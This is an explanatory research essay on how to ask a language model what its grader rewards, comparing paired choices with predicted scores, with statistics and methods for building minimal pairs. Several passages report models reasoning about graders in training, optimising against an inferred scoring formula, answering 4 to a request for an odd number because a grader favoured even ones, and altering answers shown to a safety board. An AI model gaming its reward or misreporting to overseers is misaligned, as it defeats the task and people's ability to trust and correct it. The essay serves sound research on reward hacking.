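# Choices between paired answers versus predicted scores as ways to elicit a language model's beliefs about its reward

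## What it means to ask a model what its grader rewards

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a process called the *grader* scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a second model, or a person. After enough of this training, a model may hold *reward beliefs*, meaning that it represents some outputs as ones its grader scores higher than others. Asking the model is the easiest way for researchers to find out what those beliefs are.

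One way to ask a model what its grader rewards is to show it two answers and ask which one the grader would prefer (a *pairwise choice*). Another is to show it a single answer and ask what score the grader would give it (an *absolute score*). No published study appears to have asked a model both questions about its own grader and compared the replies. The evidence for either format is therefore indirect, and comes from models that judge other models' answers, models that predict another model's scores, and models that researchers have trained to hold a known belief.

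A very small Python program can serve as an example throughout.

```python
unit_price = 4
item_count = 3
total_price = unit_price * item_count
print(total_price)
```

```python
unitPrice = 4
itemCount = 3
totalPrice = unitPrice * itemCount
print(totalPrice)
```

Both versions print 12. The first joins the words in each variable name with underscores (snake_case), as Python's official style guide recommends. The second marks the word breaks with capitals (camelCase). Nothing else differs, so the two form a *minimal pair*, meaning two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. A researcher can show the model both and ask "Which would your grader prefer?", or show it each one in a separate conversation and ask "What score would your grader give this one, from 0 to 10?"

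Suppose the model picks the snake_case answer, or predicts a score of 8 for it and 7 for the other. We can safely read either reply as a report on the grader only if several conditions hold. The first concerns whether and how the grader's scores influence the model.

### How scores shape a model

In a typical training run, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. If the grader scores snake_case programs slightly higher on average, this small advantage accumulates over many thousands of prompts. The model may end up writing snake_case nearly every time, even though no single update contains a rule about variable names.

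During training, the score is usually just a number used to compute the update, and the model does not read it. A model can therefore finish training with the rewarded habit but no real belief about reward. In defining its terms, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that a policy can consistently collect high reward without representing reward or a grader anywhere. It cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent simply learned to run right.

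What a grader can respond to depends on its type. Developers train a *reward model* on preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, until it can score any answer. It takes in the whole text, so anything in the text can change the score, including features nobody meant to reward. If the people who made the choices tended to favour code in the usual Python style, the reward model may score snake_case names slightly higher. A pass/fail test runs the program and compares its output with the expected output, so variable names don't affect the result. (Tests that call a function by name are an exception, since renaming the function makes them fail.) For a model trained only against such tests, the correct reply to the pairwise question is "neither", and the correct predicted scores for the two answers are equal.

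Real training combines different sources of reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one underlying model, describes coding environments where part of the reward comes from a grading model's judgment of how the assistant behaves. A single model may therefore have trained against many graders, some sensitive to style and some not, so a researcher who asks it about "your grader" has not specified which one.

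### Why a model might represent its grader

A model can score well by learning a separate habit for each kind of task, or by working out what the grader is likely to check. The second strategy carries over to tasks the model has not met before, so Højmark and colleagues expect continued reinforcement learning to favour it, particularly in coding, where unit tests and similar cues make it fairly clear what is rewarded. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya make a similar argument in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario, and they suspect that training with enough compute may converge on it.

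Several reports from 2026 suggest that this argument about what training selects for is right, at least for some frontier models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya read the chain of thought, the text a model produces before it answers, of OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of training that came before any safety training. The share of samples with metagaming rose on tests of both capability and alignment. It rose even in an environment where the reasoning did not get longer. The model also increasingly searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there.

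How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts from evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out the behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of production ChatGPT traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an early training snapshot that was asked to add a post to a shop's social-media scheduler and keep hashtags out of the body. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but in its reasoning the model listed what "the grader probably checks": the discount code, the web address, and the absence of hashtags. In roughly 0.1% of several hundred thousand sampled training transcripts, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. Anthropic also decoded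 the model's internal activations into short descriptions, and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's own text had raised the subject. The company does not trust this method to give precise rates, and it saw no clear cases of overt reasoning about graders in the final model.

The later card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds some causal evidence. In coding environments that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit, grader awareness grew over training, mostly as a passive expectation of being graded. Researchers then suppressed the internal representation of grader awareness in a version that differed from the released model. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls or announced that it had followed instructions, among other presentational habits, and its reward for behaviour also fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*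 (September 2026) reports a slight rise in verbalized metagaming over that model's training, varying by dataset. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions the metagaming interpretation. It revisits Schoen and Nitishinskaya's published transcripts and treats the metagaming in them as only supposed.

Even on a generous reading, these findings bear only indirectly on the snake_case question. The transcripts mostly contain guesses about what a check on *this task* will look for. A model could make such guesses well without representing anything about a grader's standing preference in variable names. And since much of the awareness never appeared in text, a model's reply to a direct question may not draw on whatever was active during training. The model may instead work out a plausible answer on the spot, as a well-read outsider could.

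### Four things that one reply can express

The reply "snake_case" may express a belief about the grader. It may also express the model's own view of quality, since snake_case is the better Python style, or a guess at what the questioner wants to hear. Or it may reflect a disposition to act, in that the model would write snake_case if given the task. The four usually agree, so one reply cannot separate them, but they do sometimes differ, and in every combination.

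In some of the Opus 4.8 training episodes, the model's belief about the grader differed from its own view of quality. Because of what it assumed about the grader, it presented an answer that its own reasoning had already shown to be wrong. A milder disagreement could arise with the Python pair if the reward model were trained on the choices of a team that routinely writes camelCase. A language model could rate snake_case as better code and still expect camelCase to score higher.

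A model can also act against its own view of quality. One late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even ones. Its reasoning led it to disregard the request and return 4. Some cases are innocent, such as when a model that rates snake_case higher edits a project that uses camelCase everywhere, where it should still write camelCase.

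*Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, not merely holding them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can reason about oversight and then disregard it in favour of other values. A model can also cheat without any beliefs about the grader, for instance by marking every difficult test "skip" out of narrow learned habit.

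A model may also answer with its guess at what the questioner wants to hear, which is the awkward case for anyone running an interview. This guess can replace the model's view of quality, as in ordinary flattery. A user who mentions spending the weekend converting a project to camelCase, and then asks which version reads better, may get a different reply from a user who just asks. The guess can also lead the model to misreport its own actions. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model submits private answers to a survey about its future powers, then gives a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. A model that alters the copy is telling the board what the board would like to read instead of what the model submitted.

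The same guess can replace a belief about the grader in a model's answer. Højmark and colleagues give suggestive examples in transcripts they picked by hand. One model, shown a contrast between what a grader rewards and what users want, recognised that it was being tested and reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another thought the stated grader preference was a trap. These models were choosing what to do rather than reporting beliefs, but the same suspicion could affect a report. The first model in effect treated the tester as the grader. A researcher who asks "which would your grader prefer?" may therefore get an answer based on what the model thinks the researcher is testing for, rather than on what it believes about its grader.

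A model can sincerely report a false belief about what its grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that correctly identifies an alignment test, where the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. If asked what the test rewards, it would sincerely give a false answer. Comparing replies with the grader's real scores therefore measures how much the model knows about its grader, and a poor result could come from insincerity or a mistaken belief.

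### Why anyone asks

The practical reason to ask a model what its grader rewards is to find flaws in the reward before a model exploits them. A model in training has had far more contact with its grader than any engineer, and some of what it learns is usable. In some of the Opus 4.8 episodes, the model inferred the scoring metric by fitting candidate formulas to a baseline score given in the task, then optimized against the inferred formula. If a model like that reliably picked camelCase as the higher-scoring version across a few hundred pairs of answers that differed only in naming style, an engineer could run the same pairs through the reward model to check the picks.

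Querying the reward model directly is better than asking the language model about it when the grader is cheap to run and the engineer already suspects that variable names affect the score. Asking is more useful when the grader is a person or is expensive to run, or when nobody has thought of the flaw yet. It is hard to test on real graders whether models can volunteer flaws that nobody has thought of, because nobody has a full list of the errors to check the replies against. For this reason, one group trained a model on documents about fictional reward-model errors.

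The other reason to ask is to interpret good behaviour. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They act differently when the grader is flawed or absent, and developers cannot tell in advance from good marks on a safety evaluation which model they have. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones, where the model saw the questions during training.

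Knowing what a model believes about its reward only partly helps explain its behaviour. An employee can know exactly how the bonus scheme works and still be honest for other reasons. Similarly, if a model answers that its grader rewards honesty, and it behaves honestly, the belief may or may not be causing the behaviour, and no question about the grader will settle which. Instead of asking, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to change what o3 checkpoints believed about the grader, then checked whether their behaviour changed.

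## What a choice and a score each measure

Even if a model reports its beliefs about reward sincerely, a choice between two answers shows only which one it expects to be rewarded more, while a predicted score shows where it expects an answer to fall on a scale. How much a researcher learns from either depends on how noisy the model's impressions are, how coarsely it reports them, and whether the grader uses a scale at all.

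### Perceived reward plus noise

A simple model from psychology applies to both formats. Suppose that each time the language model reads an answer, it forms an impression of the reward the answer would earn. The impression has a stable part, the *perceived reward* $v$, and a random part, the noise $e$, which differs between readings. The noise might come from the wording of the question, random sampling, or some incidental detail of the answer. Researchers can't observe $v$, so they infer it from the language model's replies.

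The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out what such impressions imply for choices between things like weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. A person picks A over B when the impression of A happens to be the higher of the two. In the simplest of his five cases, the noise in each impression follows a normal curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two are independent. Then

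$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a number into a probability. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is 84%. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two impressions contains the noise of both.

Reward modelling mostly uses a close relative, the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write it as follows for two answers to the same prompt $x$, where $r$ is the reward:

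$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing the first answer is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models as one formula with different curves, normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley-Terry. The choice of curve hardly matters for small reward differences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a broader probabilistic model of reward, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

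A score requires one more step. The model has to turn its impression of a single answer into a number that the question allows, and the rule for doing so is its *response function*. A simple one is

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(a + b\,(v + e)\big)$$

with the result kept between 0 and 10. The constant $a$ sets where a typical answer lands, and $b$ sets how many points one unit of perceived reward is worth. A model with a large $b$ might spread its scores from 2 to 9, while one with a small $b$ gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8. Two models with identical beliefs can therefore predict different scores. Their choices would still agree, because neither $a$ nor $b$ enters the formula for a choice.

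### What a pair cancels

Most of the reward for the small Python program depends on things other than variable names, such as whether it prints the right total, is short, and answers the prompt. If $u$ is the perceived reward for everything the two versions share, and $f$ is the extra perceived reward for using snake_case, then the snake_case version has a perceived reward of $u + f$ and the camelCase version has $u$. Both choice formulas use only the difference between these rewards, which is $f$, so $u$ cancels.

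It also cancels out, apart from rounding, when a researcher subtracts one separate score from the other. This benefit comes from building a minimal pair, so it does not favour either question format. However, two scores can distinguish a pair worth 9.0 and 8.7 from a pair worth 2.3 and 2.0, provided that the numbers are meaningful, while a choice cannot. Scores can also fail at the ends of the scale, since they cannot show a preference if the model gives both programs a 10.

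### Whether the grader's score has a true value

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's preferences by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. That calculation uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged. A reward model that gives the two Python programs −1.2 and −1.5 fits the preference data as well as one that gives them 98.8 and 98.5. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

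A language model trained against such a grader may have no way to learn the constant either. The training algorithm described earlier compares each score only with the average for the same prompt, so shifting all of that prompt's scores by a constant leaves the update unchanged. The question "What score would your grader give this, from 0 to 10?" then has no correct answer. The difference of 0.3 between the programs' scores is still meaningful. Mahan and colleagues show, by inverting the formula, that it is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the higher-scoring program, here about 1.35 to 1, or 57%.

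In practice the constant is not arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each of six reward models' scores the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. They then used the scores to select the best 30% of answers across all prompts of HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. For all six models, the answers selected with the subtraction had lower human ratings than those selected without it, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the models had trained on pairwise preferences, including the one with the largest drop. These three models' constants evidently contained some information about which prompts had good answers, even though preference training didn't require it.

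Training on ratings removes the ambiguity, because the reward model then has to match each answer's actual rating. Even for the reward model itself, picking the better answer and judging how good it is are separate skills. The same researchers trained small reward models with and without a term that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

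When a grader was trained on preferences, a researcher can supply a scale in the question, for example by asking the model what share of its own answers to the prompt the grader would score lower than a given answer. Adding a constant to all the grader's scores doesn't change that share, and the researcher can check the model's prediction by sampling answers and scoring them.

Choices do not always fit a single reward scale either. A third version of the program might have variable names in capitals. If the log-odds are 0.5 for snake_case over camelCase and 0.5 for camelCase over capitals, a single scale requires them to be 1.0 for snake_case over capitals. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and it is then unique up to a constant. Meeting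 this condition doesn't show that the scale is a belief about the grader, because a habit of favouring familiar formats also meets it perfectly, as the same paper points out. Language models also often violate the condition. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of models acting as judges, which commonly find circular choices, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

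A pass/fail grader avoids the scale problem. Its score is 1 or 0, so the natural prediction for a single answer is the probability of passing. Zero and one have fixed meanings, and a researcher can check a prediction of 0.7 by running the tests on many answers that received it. Some graders are language models that give a verdict, and these also yield a probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes it by adding up the model's probabilities for every way of writing "yes" and dividing by the total for "yes" and "no".

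Even a perfect ranking of right over wrong answers does not provide such a scale by itself. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a verifier if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect answer to the same prompt by some fixed margin. A reward model can meet that definition even if no single cutoff score separates correct from incorrect answers across all prompts.

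The pairwise question suits a pass/fail grader less well. When both programs pass, as the two Python versions do, a model forced to choose can only guess. A model might also expect one program to pass with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.98. If it always chose the first, its answers would match those of a model that was sure the second would fail.

### How many pairs each format needs

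Suppose now that a scale exists, that snake_case adds 0.3 points to the perceived reward, and that each impression has noise with a standard deviation of 1. This example treats one unit of perceived reward as one point and ignores rounding for now. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

With separate scores, the researcher subtracts one score from the other in each pair. The differences average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The usual formula for the number of pairs gives

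$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2}{0.3^2} \approx 174$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

With choices, the probability of picking snake_case under Thurstone's formula is $\Phi(0.3/1.41)$, or 58.4%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 275 pairs. Choices need more pairs than scores do because each choice records only the sign of the difference, so a pair in which snake_case seemed far better counts the same as one in which it barely won.

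If seeing the two answers side by side halves the noise in the difference, the probability of picking snake_case rises to 66.4%, and about 70 pairs are enough.

| Format | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 1.41 | 174 |
| Separate scores, rounded to whole numbers | 1.47 | 189 |
| Choices, no benefit from comparison | 1.41 | 275 |
| Choices, comparison halves the noise | 0.71 | 70 |
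| Two scores given side by side, comparison halves the noise | 0.71 | 44 |

Choices draw level with separate scores when comparison removes about a fifth of the noise. (Counting questions instead of pairs is kinder to choices, since 174 pairs take 348 separate scoring questions. But questions are cheap, and good minimal pairs take work to build.)

As the table suggests, rounding makes little difference with this much noise. The impressions land at random on either side of the rounding boundaries, so a shift of 0.3 still raises the average rounded score by 0.3. Rounding matters when there is little noise. If there were none, a difference of 0.3 would straddle a boundary in about 30% of pairs, and the other 70% would tie. For example, 7.4 and 7.7 round to 7 and 8, but 7.6 and 7.9 both round to 8. When asked to choose, a model without noise would pick snake_case every time, so six pairs would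 be enough to reach the 5% level, compared with about 25 pairs using rounded scores.

For a fixed set of pairs, then, choices beat separate scores only where comparison reduces the noise or where rounding hides the effect.

### Does comparison reduce the noise?

Thurstone's full law allows the noise in the two impressions to be related:

$$v_A - v_B = x\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A \sigma_B}$$

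Here $x$ is the observed share of choices converted to a point on the normal curve, and $r$, in this formula only, is the correlation between the two noises. Someone in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes $r$ positive, and the shared part of the noise cancels in the comparison. Halving the noise, as in the example, requires a correlation of 0.75.

The correlation can also be negative. If one specimen looks unusually good, the other may look worse beside it, an effect called contrast. With a correlation of −0.5, the example would need about 410 choices instead of 275. Thurstone guessed that contrast is strongest when the specimens have no other differences to distract the judge, as in a minimal pair. But he also thought contrast is slight when the difference itself is small, as it usually is in a minimal pair, so his theory doesn't settle whether the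 correlation for such pairs will be positive or negative.

For people, the evidence favours comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 workers in each. Some workers gave a number for every item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, and it was faster. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. For the areas of circles, 6% and 18% were wrong. The gap was smallest for advertising taglines (29% and 31%), which had no right answer and where an error meant that two workers disagreed.

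This seems odd, because anyone with two numbers can tell which is larger, so numbers should contain at least as much information as a choice. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Part of the gap may simply come from ties, because round numbers produce them and the researchers counted each tie as half an error.

They show mathematically that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as measurements accumulate, apart from constant factors. The better format therefore depends on the noise in a single measurement, not on the number of measurements. They recommend estimating that noise first, with a few questions whose answers are known. For reward beliefs, this would mean a pilot study on pairs the researcher has already run through the grader.

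Language models do not all benefit from comparison as people do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models on predicting which of two answers people prefer. On RewardBench, a standard test set, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it named the better answer and 88.0% when it scored each answer alone. On a second test set, the much smaller Prometheus-2-7B reached 81.6% with separate scores and at best 75.4% by naming a winner. Scoring both answers in a single prompt recovered nearly all of the loss. The models were judging quality rather than predicting their own reward, and all four are now old, but the results suggest that comparison helps a model only if it is capable enough to use the second answer.

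### Recovering what rounding hides

Before a language model prints "8", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "7" and "9". A researcher who can see those probabilities can calculate a *probability-weighted score* by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the model gives the snake_case program a 30% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, and the camelCase program 40%, 55% and 5%. The programs tie if each gets its most likely score, which is 8, but their weighted scores are 7.80 and 7.65.

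Weighted scores also usually agree better with human judgments. Wang, Zhang and Choi found them more accurate than the single most likely reply in 92 of 120 combinations of model, question format and test set. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise find that weighting usually works better, and that the best range of scores to offer varies by judge and dataset.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own choices. They had Llama-3.1-70B score answers on a finer scale than the original five points, weighted the scores by their probabilities, and converted the result back to the original scale. Conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. They also counted pairs as conflicts when the scores tied but the judge chose one answer over the other, so some of the original conflicts were probably due to rounding rather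 than real disagreement. Rounding does not seem to explain the conflicts that remained.

The method works less well when the model reasons before it answers. After arguing for an 8, it may give almost all the probability to "8". Wang, Zhang and Choi found narrower distributions after reasoning in every setting they measured, and a smaller benefit from weighting. Some developers also restrict access to the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* examines a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely words, which could cut off part of a 100-point scale. Repeated sampling is a cruder substitute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to score two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, by averaging ten sampled ratings.

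Choices can gain from the same treatment. A sampled "A" or "B" is a single bit, but the probability behind it is continuous, and under the Bradley-Terry formula its log-odds equal the difference in reward. A researcher who can read that probability may not need the extra hundred pairs that choices required in the example. Reading probabilities doesn't help with the missing constant, however. A weighted score of 7.80 reports the model's answer more precisely, but if the grader has no scale from 0 to 10, there is still nothing for that answer to match.

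### When the format changes the value itself

Research on human judgment suggests that the value people place on an option can depend on whether they see the options together (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*). The comparison so far has assumed that the perceived reward is the same in both formats and that they differ only in noise and rounding, in which case enough pairs would bring them into agreement.

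Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, on average $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with higher grades. All the students answered in dollars, so the form of the reply cannot explain the reversal.

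Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. The students knew what a good grade average was, but couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw the 10 beside it. An attribute like that has little influence in separate evaluation and more in joint evaluation. The same could be true of variable naming. Someone who reads only the camelCase program may not notice the names, but someone who reads both versions will see that the names are the only difference.

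If the hypothesis is right, information about the scale should make separate ratings more sensitive. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, had students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score, with each student seeing only one score. Students who were told nothing about the exam gave applicants with 1,100 and 1,400 points average ratings of 5.1 and 5.8. Other students, who were told that these were the worst and best possible scores, gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. In the same paper's study of CD player prices, a preference reversal disappeared when participants were told the usual range of sound distortion. So describing the grader's scale, which gives a question about absolute scores a correct answer, may also help the model distinguish between answers that would otherwise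 all get a 7.

Joint evaluation can also make people overstate how much a difference matters. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked students to imagine having sold copies of a book of their poems, and to predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who considered several outcomes together predicted 3.3 for 80 buyers, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who considered just one outcome predicted 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9 for the same three outcomes, differences too small to be statistically reliable. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poem result but did not consistently find the effect in the other experiment, about copying out positive or negative words, so the bias is probably less general than the original paper suggested.

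Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, observes that reversals between joint and separate evaluation leave open whether either mode is reliable. Reliability is easier to check for questions about a grader than for questions about happiness or salaries, because the answers can be compared with the grader's behaviour. That behaviour may resemble either mode. A typical reward model scores one answer at a time, but the people whose preferences trained it usually compared two.

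## Building pairs that differ only in the suspected feature

A researcher can use either a choice or two scores to learn whether the model expects snake_case to be rewarded, provided the two programs differ in nothing else. Variable names in a four-line program are easy to isolate, but length, flattery and most other features that people suspect graders of rewarding are harder because changing one usually changes something else too.

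### The effect to estimate

Statisticians call the quantity a researcher wants here the *average treatment effect*. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define it for reward models as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $X$ is a prompt, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the feature, $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts and answers. If $R$ is the score that a language model predicts, instead of the one the grader gives, the same formula describes the model's belief. A researcher can estimate both effects on the same pairs and compare them.

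The effect depends on which prompts go into the average. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. The model favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. The question "Does your grader reward lists?" therefore has no single right answer for this grader.

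The measured effect also depends on which answers the researcher starts from. Removing praise from answers that contained it, perhaps because the user had shared a poem, is a different experiment from adding praise to answers that lacked it, such as answers about tax. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and find that they can differ substantially.

### Why unedited answers mislead

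Comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without a feature can misstate the feature's effect, though it takes less work than building pairs. Suppose a grader gives working programs 8 points and broken ones 3, and ignores variable names. If 90% of the snake_case programs in the collection work and only 70% of the camelCase programs do, the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, a one-point difference that comes entirely from how many programs work.

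Reber and colleagues produced this error on purpose. In place of a reward model, they used a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length, and resampled film reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The apparent effect of length, measured as a simple difference in averages, grew even though the classifier never changed. Estimates from edited pairs stayed near zero. On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects than edited pairs did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may come from measuring it by comparing averages.

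A language model's predictions are open to the same mistake. The model may predict higher scores for the snake_case programs in a collection only because it detects that more of them work.

### Making a pair

The researcher first needs a precise description of the feature. As Reber and colleagues point out, "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" call for different edits, so they define different features. Some features make no sense for some answers. For example, when they had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". It is better to drop such prompts.

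The edit can follow a rule, as when a short script renames variables, or come from a language model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used substitutions and other rules to neutralise formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. They kept only versions close to the original, and for maths and code they also required key elements such as numbers to stay intact. They concede that some edits may still remove useful information or leave part of the targeted feature in place.

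A simple rule can't write a compliment that fits its context, so researchers often use a language model as the *rewriter*. The main difficulty is stopping it from improving the answer. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to keep the approximate length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes and even harmful content alone unless the edit required changing them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first used a model to find the exact words that showed the feature, so that the rewriter could change only those words where possible.

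The researcher then has to check the result. For the Python pair, running both programs confirms that they still print 12. For prose, Wang and colleagues used several checks:

- They asked a model whether the edited answer had the feature. For 16 of their 17 features, more than 90% of the edits did. The exception, at 77%, was a feature that called for long bullet points, perhaps because the rewriters also had instructions to preserve length.
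- Another prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10 for how well the edit had left everything else alone. The vast majority of pairs scored 9 or 10.
- They showed a model the pair without naming the feature and asked it what had changed. It nearly always gave the right answer.
- They repeated the edits with rewriters from three companies and compared the effects.

The guessing test is probably the most informative, because a model that doesn't know what to look for may notice an unintended change. But language models ran all of these checks, and they may overlook side effects that they tend to produce themselves. Simple measurements would be a useful addition, such as the word count of each version, the share of words changed, and how probable a separate language model finds the text, which is a rough guide to fluency.

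### Rewriting twice

Even a careful rewrite changes more than the intended feature. GPT-4o, for example, almost always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change. A researcher who compares an original answer with its rewrite will therefore include the effect of these corrections in the feature's measured effect. The rewriter's style can also affect the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models and found that the scores of all five depended slightly on how much a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model.

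The remedy in RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, is to rewrite twice. If an answer $y$ has the feature, the rewriter removes it and then, starting from that new version, puts it back. The researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

Here $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is the answer after the rewriter removes the feature, and $\text{Re}(\cdot, 1)$ puts it back. For an answer that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling.

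Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and had a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

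The method is guaranteed to give the right average only if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's. Fixing typos probably satisfies both conditions. Changing length probably violates the first, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer tends to add facts and one that shortens it tends to cut them.

Rewriting an answer twice may also shrink the difference in length being tested. In one published example, an informal list of the advantages of solid-state drives, the original scored 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. The apparent benefit of length falls from 0.040 to about 0.01 when the two rewrites are compared. Part of that drop must come from removing the effect of the rewrites' tidier formatting. But the first item was four words long in the original list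 and still a full explanation in the shortened version, so the two rewrites may differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite did, which would also shrink the effect. Anyone using the method for length should report how many words separate the two versions.

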